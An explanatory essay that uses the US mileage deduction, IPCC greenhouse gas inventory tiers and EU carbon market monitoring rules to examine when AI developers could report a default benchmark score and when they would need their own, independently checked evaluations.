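# Tiered standards for reporting AI evaluation results: when a default benchmark is enough and when a developer must measure for itself

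## What a tiered reporting standard is, and what it trades off

A tiered reporting standard is a set of rules that lets some reporters use a common default method and requires others to measure their own case more closely. Governments use such standards in areas including greenhouse gas emissions, bank capital and fuel economy. In artificial intelligence, the default method would be a common benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The standard would specify when a developer may report only a new model's benchmark score and when it must test the model more carefully.

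DualChem shows why the answer matters for safety. The data company Scale AI released this chemistry benchmark in October 2026 with a US government centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models, which generally got about half the questions right, and the best reached roughly 67%. If the next model scores 60%, readers can compare it with the others, but they can't tell whether it would have reached 75% with clearer instructions or better software. For potentially dangerous knowledge, that may matter more than the ranking.

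### Defaults, tiers and triggers

The US tax rules for business driving are an everyday example of a tiered standard. The IRS, the US tax authority, lets self-employed drivers calculate their car deduction in two ways. They can multiply their business miles by a published rate, which the IRS's *Standard mileage rates* lists as 72.5 cents per mile for the first half of 2026 and 76 cents for the second. Or they can add up the car's actual costs, such as fuel, repairs, insurance and depreciation, and deduct the share due to business miles.

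The published rate is a default value, which a reporter may use in place of its own measurement. The two methods are tiers, and a higher tier needs more specific data and more work. A trigger is a rule for when a reporter must move to a higher tier. Here the trigger is fleet size. Anyone who operates five or more cars at the same time may not use the mileage rate.

Suppose two drivers each cover 10,000 business miles in the second half of 2026. One drives a small hybrid that costs $5,000 to run over that distance, and the other drives a van that costs $9,500. Under the default, both get $7,600. That is too high for the hybrid and too low for the van, and it hides that the van costs nearly twice as much. But the default is very easy to apply, and a tax inspector needs to check little beyond the mileage.

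Drivers who qualify for both methods may work out the deduction each way and claim the larger one. The van driver will then measure and the hybrid driver will take the default, and together they will claim $17,100 against true costs of $14,500. This is reasonable in a tax code but bad in a standard meant to find something out, because every reporter picks the method whose error suits it. The IRS does limit switching. A car's owner can use the mileage rate only if they choose it in the car's first year of business use, and someone who chooses it for a leased car must keep it for the whole lease.

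Defaults also go out of date. The IRS raised the rate in mid-2026 because of fuel costs. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS raises standard mileage rates for remainder of 2026* (2026) cites a 38% increase in the average price of regular gasoline between January 8 and July 15. The mileage rate rose less than 5%. Fuel is only one of the costs it covers, so a driver whose costs are mostly fuel was probably worse served by the default in July than in January.

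In AI, the default is usually a fixed procedure for running an evaluation the same way on every model, because nobody can look up a new model's score in a table. The alternative is a developer-specific measurement, which is an evaluation adapted to one developer's model, tools and intended use, and documented by the developer or an outside evaluator. Moving from the default to a developer-specific measurement involves a tradeoff like the one in greenhouse gas accounting, where IIED (2023) notes that higher tiers generally improve accuracy but add cost and complexity.

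The word "tier" has another meaning in AI safety. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses it in its *Issue Brief* to describe who may see the results of a biology evaluation: the public, a trusted network of experts, or nobody outside the company. Those tiers don't describe how the developer obtained the results.

### The error model

The same model can get different scores on the same benchmark depending on the harness, the number of trials and any elicitation. The harness is the software, tools and instructions through which the model attempts the questions. A trial is one attempt at a question, and evaluators often run several per question because a model can answer differently each time. Elicitation means adjusting prompts, tools and settings to bring out the level of capability that evaluators want to measure.

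A simple way to think about this is to split the score into parts:

reported score = true capability + systematic error of the method + random error

The science of measurement distinguishes these two kinds of error. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines systematic error as the part of measurement error that stays constant or varies predictably when someone repeats the measurement, and random error as the part that varies unpredictably. It says that a measurer can correct for systematic error if its size is known, and that people generally assume random error averages out to zero. JCGM defines measurement accuracy as closeness to the true value, so a reported score is accurate when both errors are small.

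Comparability is a different property. It is the degree to which two reported results differ only because the things measured differ. Subtracting one developer's score from another's shows what it requires:

score A − score B = (true A − true B) + (systematic A − systematic B) + (random A − random B)

Systematic errors distort a comparison between models only when they differ from one model to another. If a method understates every model by ten points, each score is wrong but the gaps between models are right. If it understates one model by twenty points and another by five, the gap between them is off by fifteen points, even if everyone followed the same procedure. The figures below are invented and leave out random error.

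| | True capability | Shared default, equal errors | Shared default, unequal errors | Each developer's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 60 | 50 | 68 |
| Model B | 60 | 50 | 55 | 54 |
| A minus B | 10 | 10 | −5 | 14 |

In the last column, each developer's score is closer to its model's true capability than the score from the default with equal errors. But the gap between the models is now 14 points instead of 10, because one developer did a better job than the other. Which tier is better depends a lot on how the reader will use the number. Someone who wants to rank the models should prefer the default with equal errors. But if a developer must add safeguards to any model whose true capability is 65 or more, the developer's own method is better, because it puts Model A at 68, while the default puts it at 60 and Model A would wrongly go without safeguards.

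It seems fairly plausible that a shared default for scoring has similar errors for every model. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends that evaluators always use the same criteria and graders. Generating the answers is harder to standardise. The guide points out that testing a model with a prompt that works badly for it is a poor way to learn what it could do with a suitable one. How strictly to fix the prompts and settings therefore depends on the goal.

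The essay *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* acknowledges that developers may train their models to work well with particular tools or in a particular harness, in which case a common harness would handicap some models more than others. It still favours standard conditions, because developers' own methods differ so much that readers routinely compare numbers that aren't comparable. When a company wants to use its own tools, the essay proposes that an outside auditor run both set-ups and publish both scores. This seems like a good compromise if the auditor has the resources, since the gap between the two scores gives readers some idea of how much the default misses.

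Training data can also make errors differ between developers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from ISED, the Canadian government department that houses the country's AI safety institute, describes how public test questions end up in the data developers use to train later models. This raises scores by an amount that depends on what each developer's data contained, and using the same procedure for every developer doesn't remove the increase. Keeping some questions secret helps. Some other errors are easier to correct. For instance, when an AI grader misclassifies a model's refusals, human reviewers can catch the mistakes by checking a sample. ISED also warns that rigid reporting standards may encourage gaming, which is a drawback of any default that developers know in advance.

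All of this assumes that developers are trying to measure the same thing. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of discussions among the International Network's members, allows an evaluation to target either a model's best performance or its performance in the use the evaluator expects. The true values of these can be quite different, so if one developer reports best performance and another reports performance in expected use, their scores aren't comparable even when both are perfectly accurate.

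### How much of a difference is chance

Random error is the easiest part of the model to estimate, usually with a confidence interval. ISED gives the example of an AI model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for which the 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%. If evaluators repeated the test many times with different but similar questions and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the AI model's true success rate. The same calculation gives a rival that answers 87 correctly an interval of about 79% to 92%. The two intervals overlap heavily, so the higher score may not mean that the rival is better.

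Two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference is real, so an interval for the difference itself is a better guide than overlap. If the two models answered separate sets of 100 questions, the interval for the four-point lead runs from about −6 to +14 points, which includes zero. Each model would need to answer around 600 questions for the interval around a lead of that size to just exclude zero. Using the same questions for both models usually narrows the interval, because hard questions tend to lower both scores.

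It also matters which population of questions the score is meant to describe. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The second has wider intervals because the benchmark's questions are only a sample of that universe. NIST analysed 22 models on three benchmarks. On one of them, a set of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark itself but not on the wider universe. Running more trials per question reduces the noise from a model's inconsistency but can't make up for having too few questions.

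A developer's own measurement can have more random error than the default, because the questions it uses to tune its prompts can't also be used for the final score. If it tunes on 75 questions out of 100 and then gets 21 of the remaining 25 right, the confidence interval runs from about 65% to 94%. The developer has probably reduced its systematic error, but its random error is much larger. A confidence interval of this kind doesn't include systematic error, so running ten thousand questions through a faulty harness will give a very narrow interval around the wrong number.

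### Three questions for any tiered standard

The same three questions are useful for any tiered standard: what is the default, what forces a reporter to move up, and who checks the higher tier? For business driving, the answers are the published mileage rate, the use of a fifth car, and the tax authority, which can enforce drivers' legal duty to substantiate their expenses. I think the checking is especially important, because a reporter that designs its own measurement makes many more choices and could bias each one towards the result that suits it.

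Other fields have complete tiered standards, with a default, a trigger and a check, but AI has only parts of one. Some common defaults exist, such as DualChem. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes another, a voluntary programme launched in July 2026 in which NIST tests models on hidden data with common metrics and scoring. There is less agreement on how to run such tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on a draft guide until March 2026, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Guidance on deeper tests is at an even earlier stage. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a first draft for comment on November 24, with a deadline of February 22. Uplift is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it.

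Some companies' safety frameworks and some laws include triggers for further testing, but no AI regime has yet combined them with a common default and an independent check. The independent check is perhaps the weakest part. Evaluators told NPR in September 2026 (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*) that no standards govern how they work with AI companies or what their reports include, and NPR found no law that requires outside evaluation. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, had agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release but got four. The voluntary standard it follows suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

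## National greenhouse gas inventories: default factors, national factors and measurement

Countries report their greenhouse gas emissions under one of the most developed tiered standards. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, publishes the methods, and the rules of the Paris Agreement require countries to use them. A national inventory estimates the emissions from each type of source, such as power stations and cattle, and the carbon removed from the air by each type of sink, such as growing forests. Hanle and Alcobé (2023), in *Promoting accuracy in GHG inventories through use of higher-tier methods*, a guide for developing countries, put the number of categories of sources and sinks at over 100. The first inventories under the current rules were due by the end of 2024, and new ones are due every two years. The least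 developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion.

The simplest estimates all use the same equation:

emissions = activity data × emission factor

Activity data are quantities such as the litres of diesel a country burns or the number of cows it keeps. The emission factor is the amount of gas emitted per litre or per cow. Governments often have activity data already, because they count fuel sales and livestock for other reasons. Emission factors are usually harder to get, and the tiers differ mainly in where these factors come from.

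*Introduction* (Paustian, Ravindranath and colleagues, 2006), the opening chapter of the IPCC's volume on farming and land use, defines three tiers. In Tier 1, a country takes its emission factors from the IPCC's published tables. In Tier 2, it can keep the same equation but uses factors based on national or regional data, usually with more detailed activity data. Tier 3 covers models and repeated measurements tailored to a country's circumstances. The IPCC defines its tiers by type of method, whereas the EU's carbon market defines its tiers by how much uncertainty it permits.

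### Methane from cattle, tier by tier

Microbes in a cow's stomach produce methane as they break down its feed. *Emissions from Livestock and Manure Management* (Gavrilova, Leip and colleagues, 2019) gives default emission factors for each region. The defaults for a dairy cow are 138 kg of methane a year in North America, 126 kg in Western Europe, 87 kg in Latin America and 73 kg in the Indian subcontinent. Cows that are larger and give more milk eat more, so they emit more. The North American factor is based on 10,250 kg of milk per cow each year, and the Indian one on 1,900 kg. The IPCC's experts derived these defaults by applying the Tier 2 method to regional data, so a country that uses Tier 1 is in effect assuming that its cows match the regional average.

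Under Tier 1, a hypothetical Latin American country with 2 million dairy cows would estimate its emissions at 2,000,000 × 87 kg, or 174,000 tonnes of methane a year. If the country knows how many of its cows live on high-productivity farms, it can use an intermediate method, Tier 1a, which has separate defaults of 103 kg for those cows and 78 kg for the rest. With half the herd in each group, the total is 181,000 tonnes.

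For Tier 2 the country calculates its own factor:

emission factor = gross energy × (Y ÷ 100) × 365 ÷ 55.65

Gross energy is the energy in a cow's daily feed, in megajoules. Y is the percentage of that energy that the cow turns into methane, and 55.65 is the number of megajoules in a kilogram of methane. Suppose a country estimates from national data on body weight, milk and diet that its average cow eats 230 megajoules a day. The IPCC suggests a Y of 6.5% for low-yielding dairy cows, so each cow releases 14.95 megajoules of methane a day, or about 98 kg a year. If the cows graze entirely on poor pasture, the IPCC suggests a Y of 7%, which raises the factor to about 106 kg.

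| Method | Methane per cow (kg a year) | Herd total (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, regional default | 87 | 174,000 |
| Tier 1a, half the herd in each group | 90.5 | 181,000 |
| Tier 2, Y of 6.5% | 98 | 196,000 |
| Tier 2, Y of 7% | 106 | 211,000 |

A Tier 2 estimate can still contain a default. Gavrilova and colleagues want countries to derive their own Y but let them use the suggested values, which have an uncertainty of ±20%. That uncertainty alone gives the 98 kg estimate a range of 78 to 118 kg, which includes the Tier 1 default. The country now knows more about what its cows eat, but it can't yet be confident that the Tier 1 default was wrong.

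Tier 2 has a clearer advantage when a herd is changing. Suppose the same cows ate only 200 megajoules a day ten years ago. Tier 2 estimates emissions of 85 kg per cow then and 98 kg now, an increase of 15%. A country that used the default of 87 kg in both years would report no change. It would also miss any reduction from better feed, because the default would stay the same. Gavrilova and colleagues therefore recommend Tier 2 whenever it is important to capture a trend in productivity.

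Tier 3 replaces the single percentage with a more detailed account of digestion. The Netherlands uses a model of how feed passes through the gut to estimate methane from its dairy cows, and the United States uses similar models to refine Y for different states. Researchers can test such models by, for instance, putting a cow in a sealed chamber and measuring the gas it gives off. Because Tier 3 leaves so much to the country, Gavrilova and colleagues ask for wide international peer review of the method. They also say a country should count the effect of a new feed additive only for animals it can show are receiving it.

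### Which sources need a higher tier

Using Tier 2 or 3 for every category would be very expensive, so the IPCC directs effort towards "key" categories. *Methodological Choice and Identification of Key Categories* (Goodwin, Paciornik and Gillenwater, 2019) sets out the main test. A country divides each category's emissions by the total for all categories, counting removals by sinks as positive numbers so that they don't cancel out emissions. It then ranks the categories from largest to smallest and adds up their shares until they reach 95%. The categories included in that sum are key, and the country should generally use a higher tier for them.

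In Finland's 2016 inventory, existing forest was the largest category, absorbing about 36 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and making up 32% of the total. Coal and other solid fuels in the energy industries made up 8%, and diesel for road transport 7%. The eight largest categories together made up 66%. According to the GHG Institute, which trains people to compile inventories, the IPCC chose a 95% threshold after looking at several inventories because that share of emissions generally covers about 90% of the uncertainty.

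Ranking categories by their size in a single year can miss those that are changing quickly, so Goodwin and colleagues add a trend test. It ranks categories by their contribution to change and again uses a 95% cut-off. For example, if a category grows from 100 to 300 units while the national total grows from 10,000 to 10,400, the category is only about 3% of the total, but its growth equals half of the net change.

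A country can also rank categories by how much they add to the inventory's uncertainty, for which Hanle and Alcobé give a cut-off of 90%. The order can then be quite different. A category that makes up 10% of emissions and is known to within 2% could be wrong by 0.2% of the national total, while one that makes up 2% and is known to within 50% could be wrong by 1%. The smaller category therefore deserves more attention if the aim is to reduce error.

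Countries could get around the 95% rule by splitting a large category into many small ones, none of which would be key. Goodwin and colleagues therefore warn against very fine splits and advise countries to keep together sources estimated with the same method and factor.

A more serious weakness is that a country must estimate each source before ranking them, and the first estimate usually comes from Tier 1. If the default badly understates a source, the source may fall outside the 95% and never get the measurement that would reveal the mistake. An AI standard could fail in the same way if it let developers skip further testing after a low score on the default benchmark, because the low score might come from a harness that suits the model badly. The IPCC partly addresses this problem by relying on judgement, and Goodwin and colleagues ask countries to add categories that they expect to grow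 substantially, that are the target of efforts to cut emissions, or that they suspect are very uncertain.

### The decision tree for forest land

The IPCC turns these rules into decision trees for particular sources. Paustian and colleagues give one for land that remains forest. It works roughly as follows.

1. Does the country have managed forests? If not, it reports that the category doesn't occur.
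2. Does it already have advanced methods and detailed data? If so, it uses Tier 3, whether or not forest land is a key category.
3. If not, is forest land a key category? If it isn't, the country may use default factors, or its own if it has the data.
4. If forest land is key, which of its subcategories are significant? These are living biomass, dead wood and litter, and soils. A subcategory is significant if it accounts for 25–30% of the category's emissions or removals.
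5. For a significant subcategory, the country uses national factors under Tier 2, and if it has no national data it should develop or obtain some. For the others it uses whichever tier suits the data it has.

If biomass accounts for 70% of a country's forest removals, soils for 20% and dead matter for 10%, only biomass needs Tier 2. Paustian and colleagues explicitly allow combining tiers in this way. This saves a lot of work, because measuring carbon in forest soils across a country means taking samples at many sites.

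A note to the tree refers countries with limited resources to an exception. Under Goodwin and colleagues' general decision tree, a country that lacks data for a key category may stay on Tier 1 if collecting the data would seriously jeopardise its work on other key categories. It must document why and give the category priority for future improvement.

The IPCC has sometimes been stricter. Its older paper *Methodological Choice* advised countries to use a simpler method for key sources only when data or other resources were "absolutely unavailable". For data, this meant that a country had tried every way of collecting them. For livestock, the GHG Institute's *Highlights from IPCC Good Practice Guidance* says a country should also show that it is taking steps to collect the missing information.

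The Paris Agreement's rules are even softer. Hanle and Alcobé explain that a country "should make every effort" to use the recommended tier for key categories but "shall" document its reasons if it doesn't, so only the explanation is mandatory. Expert reviewers respond to a missed "shall" with a recommendation and to a missed "should" with only an encouragement. Developing countries that need flexibility may also lower the cut-off for key categories from 95% of emissions to 85%, which leaves them with fewer key categories.

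This leniency makes sense for a country that might otherwise report nothing, but it would be harder to justify for a company that can afford to train a leading AI model.

Many countries probably still rely on Tier 1, though there seems to be no published count. A count would need a careful definition, since the same country may use Tier 1 for goats and Tier 3 for forests. Hanle and Alcobé note that even some developed countries apply Tier 1 to some key categories after 25 years of submitting inventories. They also cite a 2022 paper by a UN advisory group in which 43% of the least developed countries and small island states named the inventory as the hardest part of their climate reporting. About 83% of the difficulties concerned data and information or methods and tools. Many of the least developed countries have told the UN that they can't use higher tiers because they have no national emission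 factors.

### Recalculating earlier years

Letting countries choose different tiers makes their inventories harder to compare. If a neighbour of the invented country had identical cows but stayed on Tier 1, it would report 87 kg per cow instead of 98, and the whole difference would come from the method. The IPCC tolerates such differences. One of its brochures describes the simpler methods as "comparable good practice methods" for countries with fewer resources, and its principle of comparability mostly concerns shared categories, definitions and reporting tables. Two countries can therefore meet the principle and still have very different systematic errors.

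The IPCC is much stricter about comparing a country with its own past. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends using the same method and data sources for every year as far as possible, so that changes in the figures reflect real changes in emissions. Suppose the invented country adopts its national factor in 2025 but doesn't recalculate earlier years. Reported methane rises from 174,000 to 196,000 tonnes, even if nothing has changed on any farm. A government that had promised to cut emissions below their 2015 level would appear to be failing only because it had improved its measurements.

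To avoid this, the country recalculates every earlier year with the Tier 2 equation, using that year's data on cows, milk and feed. For most countries the series has to start in 1990. Developing countries that need flexibility must cover at least the base year of their climate pledge and every year from 2020.

Often the old data don't exist, and a country has to fill the gap with what the IPCC calls splicing techniques. It can interpolate between years with data, extrapolate a trend, or use a related statistic with a longer history, such as national milk production. It can also run both the Tier 1 and Tier 2 methods for the years when it has data for both. If Tier 2 consistently gives 10% more than Tier 1, the country can raise its older Tier 1 estimates by 10%.

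This kind of scaling works only if the ratio between the two methods' estimates is stable. In the example above it isn't, because Tier 2 gives 2% less than the default at the start of the decade and 13% more at the end. Raising all the older estimates by 13% would erase the increase that Tier 2 showed.

An AI developer that changes its harness has a similar problem when it compares a new model with an old one. It could rerun the old model in the new harness, which should usually be easier than recalculating emissions for 1990, since that can require data on what cattle ate that year.

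### Chile, Colombia and South Africa

Hanle and Alcobé's guide describes the work three countries did to move to a higher tier. It doesn't give the cost of any of the moves or the change in the country's estimates, so readers can't judge whether the gain in accuracy was worth the money.

Chile moved from Tier 1 to Tier 3 for its forests. In its first two inventories, it assumed that the area of regrowing forest stayed constant from 1984 to 2006 and relied on expert judgement for how fast trees grew, so its figures showed the same carbon gain every year, whatever was happening in the forests. Chile already had a national forest survey, which covers a quarter of its field plots each year. It began using the survey's growth data in the inventory it published in 2014, but the survey left out remote areas, so experts had to estimate growth there. An internationally funded project between 2015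 and 2018 extended the survey to the islands of the far south. Chile then built a growth model to show how its forests change over time. The main difficulty was persuading the agencies that held the data, which had other purposes, that the inventory mattered.

Colombia moved to Tier 2 for cattle mainly because it wanted access to programmes that pay for emission reductions, and a fixed default doesn't reflect the effect of better feed or grazing. It divided the country into ten livestock regions and its cattle into seven types. Seven of the regions had no high-yielding dairy cows, which left 63 combinations, each with one factor for methane from digestion and another for manure.

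Colombia also adapted the IPCC's equations, which describe cattle of European origin, because more than 80% of its livestock comes from Indian breeds. It concluded that the IPCC's values for Y might understate emissions from cows on its very poor and varied pastures, so it replaced them with a published equation based on diet. Colombia could do all this because it already had a detailed livestock census, a database of pasture quality and a map of farm types.

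South Africa measured the carbon in its liquid fuels, with support from the German development agency GIZ and the World Resources Institute. In a project that began in 2021, a contractor took samples from filling stations along major roads in several provinces, in summer and winter, and a laboratory tested them for carbon and energy content. The budget limited the number of samples. Equipment for measuring carbon in gases wasn't available, so the team calculated the figure for liquefied petroleum gas. It published the resulting factors in a journal, and South Africa planned to apply them to every year of its inventory for 2000 to 2022. It also added them to an IPCC database from which countries with similar fuels can borrow them.

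South Africa's task was probably the easiest of the three. A few fuels from a few suppliers vary much less than cattle or forests, so a modest number of samples can represent the whole country.

### When a default beats a national factor

Higher tiers are generally more accurate, but this depends on the quality of the national data. The IPCC says national methods are better than the defaults if they are well documented, represent the country's circumstances better and give comparable and consistent results for each year.

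The second condition is easy to fail. Suppose a country's cows really eat an average of 210 megajoules a day, which implies about 90 kg of methane each. The agriculture ministry collects its feed data from large commercial farms, because they keep records, and finds an average of 260 megajoules. Its Tier 2 factor is then 111 kg, which is 24% too high, while the regional default of 87 kg would have been only 3% too low. The IPCC's answers identify this kind of bias, which arises when a country applies a factor estimated from part of a population to all of it.

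Even a representative survey can produce an inaccurate estimate if it measures something badly. Gavrilova and colleagues calculate that a 10% change in the assumed digestibility of feed changes estimated methane by 12–20%. In the invented country, the national factor differed from the default by 13%. A moderate error in digestibility could therefore change the estimate by as much as the whole correction Tier 2 was meant to make.

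A higher-tier method hasn't necessarily failed if its uncertainty range is wider. The IPCC explains that a detailed method sometimes reveals sources of variation that the simple one ignored, in which case the Tier 1 range was too narrow. A country may also split its data into smaller groups, which reduces bias but leaves fewer observations in each. A standard that rewarded narrow ranges would discourage both practices.

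Hanle and Alcobé suggest keeping the Tier 1 estimate as a check on the higher tier. If the two differ, the country should find out why, though the default may just not have fit. If they agree, the country still gains some evidence that the default suits it. This check takes almost no work, and it would have led the ministry in the example to ask why its cows seemed to emit so much more than the regional average.

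Measuring may not lower a country's reported emissions. The IPCC designs its methods to be accurate and offers no guidance on making conservative estimates, so a default may be too low for one country and too high for another. Colombia had reason to think that the standard values understated methane from its cattle. A country in that position may report higher emissions after measuring, which gives it a reason to stay on Tier 1.

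## The EU carbon market: tiers set by permitted uncertainty, and defaults that cost money

In the EU carbon market, a power station or factory has to hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it reports, so it saves money by under-reporting. If a plant emits 100,000 tonnes a year and its fuel meter reads 5% low, it saves 5,000 allowances, or €400,000 at €80 each. A government doesn't usually save money by underestimating methane from its cattle. The EU therefore regulates measurement much more tightly than the IPCC does. The EU's rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018), better known as the Monitoring and Reporting Regulation.

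### Tiers as limits on error

A plant usually calculates its emissions much as a country does, by multiplying the fuel it burns by an emission factor. The European Commission defines the tiers for the amount of fuel by the largest uncertainty each one permits. The last column below applies these limits to an invented plant that burns only natural gas and emits 100,000 tonnes a year.

| Tier | Permitted uncertainty in the amount of fuel | Effect on the plant's emissions |
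|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±7.5% | ±7,500 tonnes |
| 2 | ±5% | ±5,000 tonnes |
| 3 | ±2.5% | ±2,500 tonnes |
| 4 | ±1.5% | ±1,500 tonnes |

The limits apply to a full year's fuel. Uncertainty here means a 95% interval that covers both systematic and random error, so the standard is more demanding than the confidence intervals usually reported with benchmark scores. Some activities have different limits. For flared gas, which is probably harder to meter, Tier 1 permits ±17.5%.

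The operator, the company that runs the plant, can choose how to meet the limit. It can meter the fuel as it burns, or add up deliveries and adjust for changes in stock. It can also rely on an independent supplier's invoices if the supplier's meter is at least as good as its own. Whichever method it chooses, it must calculate the uncertainty, including errors from calibration and from how staff use the meter. At least once a year, it must compare its calibration results with the limit.

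The first idea to take from this market is to state the required accuracy and leave the method open. A coal plant with a weighbridge and a gas plant with a flow meter can both reach Tier 3. A reader then knows the largest likely error in each fuel figure without having to know what equipment was used. Operators can also adopt a cheaper meter without waiting for the Commission to rewrite its tiers.

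The Commission takes the idea furthest in its "fall-back" method, for plants where even Tier 1 is impossible or too expensive for some fuels. The operator may use any method for those fuels if it calculates the uncertainty every year, following the JCGM's guide or an equivalent standard. The uncertainty for the whole plant must stay within 7.5%, 5% or 2.5%, depending on the plant's size.

For emission factors, however, the Commission defines tiers by method, as the IPCC does. Tier 1 again uses published factors and Tier 2 national ones, though Tier 2 also allows an estimate from a related property such as the fuel's density. Tier 3 generally requires laboratory analysis of the fuel the plant burns. The Commission probably defines these tiers by method because nobody can tell how wrong a standard factor is for a particular delivery of coal until a laboratory has tested it.

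A standard for AI evaluations would face the same difficulty. A laboratory can calibrate a gas meter against a reference of known value. Evaluators can calculate the random error in a benchmark score, but they rarely have a model of known true capability to calibrate the harness against. A rule that scores must be accurate to within five points would therefore be very hard to enforce.

### Which plants need which tier

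The tier a plant must use depends on its size. The Commission puts plants into three categories by their average yearly emissions in the previous trading period, a multi-year phase of the market. Category A covers plants that emit up to 50,000 tonnes, category B covers those that emit more than 50,000 and up to 500,000, and category C covers anything larger. Category A plants can use the lower tiers in a separate list of minimum requirements. Plants in categories B and C must generally use the highest tier for both the amount of fuel and the emission factor, though standard commercial fuels such as diesel need only the minimum tier for the emission factor.

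A plant's category depends on emissions that a verifier has already checked. A new plant without such figures must make a conservative estimate, one designed not to be too low. This makes it harder for a plant to stay in a lenient category because of a poor first measurement, a weakness of the IPCC's test for key categories.

Within a plant, small fuel streams face less demanding rules. If the invented plant burned several fuels, its operator could label some streams "minor" as long as together they emitted less than 10,000 tonnes (10% of the plant's emissions). It could use a lower tier for these if it showed that the required one was infeasible or too expensive. It could label streams "de minimis" if together they emitted less than 2,000 tonnes, and estimate their emissions conservatively. A back-up diesel generator might fall into this group. Because the limits apply to the streams' combined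 emissions, splitting a large stream into many small ones wouldn't qualify it for the easier rules.

Operators of plants that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year have the easiest rules. They can work from purchase records, skip the uncertainty calculation, and use Tier 1 throughout without proving that a higher tier would cost too much. They must still use a more accurate method if it takes no extra effort. If a plant goes over 25,000 tonnes, its operator has to tell the authority and submit a new monitoring plan. The operator can keep the simple rules only by showing that the plant hadn't exceeded the threshold in the past five years and won't do so again.

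### When a better meter costs too much

A larger plant can use a lower tier if the required one is technically infeasible or would incur "unreasonable costs". The Commission defines unreasonable costs with a formula. A cost is unreasonable if it exceeds this benefit:

benefit per year = improvement in uncertainty × average annual emissions from the fuel × €80

The Commission set the €80 reference price for one allowance in October 2023. The operator spreads the cost of equipment over its useful life, so a €900,000 meter that lasts ten years counts as €90,000 a year plus upkeep.

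Suppose the invented plant measures its gas to within ±5%. It is in category B, so it should reach ±1.5%. The yearly costs in this table are also invented.

| New meter | Improvement | Tonnes | Benefit per year | Cost per year | Reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±2.5% | 2.5 points | 2,500 | €200,000 | €120,000 | Yes |
| ±1.5% | 3.5 points | 3,500 | €280,000 | €300,000 | No |

The operator can therefore avoid the best meter but should install the middle one. If the middle meter cost more than €200,000 a year, the plant could stay at ±5%, which is Tier 2. A category B plant can't normally go lower, because the exception for a main fuel allows at most two tiers below the requirement. Category C plants can drop only one. An authority may let a plant go lower for a transitional period if the operator has a plan that says how and when the plant will reach the tier it would otherwise have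 to meet.

Whether a plant must buy a better meter can depend on its current uncertainty. Suppose the best meter cost €250,000 a year instead. A plant at ±5% would have to buy it, since the benefit is €280,000. For a plant already at ±2.5%, the benefit would be only 1,000 tonnes, worth €80,000, so it could refuse.

The formula also simplifies by treating the whole reduction in uncertainty as if it were money saved. An unbiased meter is as likely to read high as low, so its errors would roughly cancel out over many years. The €80 is better understood as a decision about how much society should pay for accuracy. Because the figure is fixed, operators and officials don't have to argue about how much to pay for each meter's accuracy.

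When nobody can calculate an improvement's effect in advance, as when laboratory analysis replaces a standard emission factor, the Commission instead assumes a benefit of 1% of the fuel's emissions. The invented plant would therefore have to pay up to €80,000 a year for analysis, even if its standard factor turned out to be almost exactly right. The assumption is crude, but without it a plant would have to measure its error before anyone could require it to measure. An operator also can't call improvements unreasonable if they cost no more than €4,000 a year in total, or €1,000 for a plant with low emissions.

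### Approval before the year, verification after it

Two outside bodies check the operator's work. A national authority approves the plant's monitoring plan, which names the tier for each fuel and comes with evidence that the meters meet their limits. A verifier, an auditor accredited as competent, then checks each annual report. The operator must keep records that would let either body reproduce its figures. Verification should give "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence, that the report contains no material misstatement. Verifiers also recommend improvements, which operators must take into account the following year. Laboratories that analyse fuel generally need accreditation too.

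This arrangement settles most arguments about method before anyone knows the result. An operator needs approval to change tiers, and the authority may approve a new default value only if the operator shows it is more accurate. Unlike many drivers under the US mileage rules, an operator can't switch to whichever method suits it best that year.

Plants usually have to fill gaps in their data with high estimates. Some plants measure carbon dioxide directly in the chimney, and if the sensor fails, the operator replaces each missing hour with the average concentration plus twice the standard deviation. With an average of 10% and a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, the operator would have to assume 11%. This gives the operator a good reason to repair the sensor quickly.

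### The levy on imports

The EU applies a similar idea to imports on a much larger scale. Since January 2026 its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism has put a carbon price on imported goods such as steel, cement and fertiliser, to keep factories from moving to countries with weaker climate policies. National Law Review's *Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) explains that this price follows the price of EU allowances. Importers can declare either the goods' actual production emissions or a default value for the product and country of origin. For actual emissions, a verifier must normally visit the factory in the first year and at least once every two years after that.

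The default adds a percentage mark-up to the estimated emissions. *Provisional CBAM Calculation Values Pass Committee Vote*, from OPIS, which reports commodity prices, lists the mark-up as 10% in 2026, 20% in 2027 and 30% from 2028. The mark-up is lower for fertilisers.

Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2621* (2025), a page on a Norwegian website about EU law, reproduces the Commission's reasons for adding a mark-up to default emissions values. Mainly, the levy would fail if importers could declare defaults lower than their true emissions. A country's average is too low for its dirtier factories, so the mark-up allows for the spread around the average. The Commission couldn't easily verify data on individual factories abroad, so it based the mark-up on how much factories inside the EU differ from the EU average. It phased the mark-up in to avoid a sudden jump in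 prices and because there might be too few verifiers at first.

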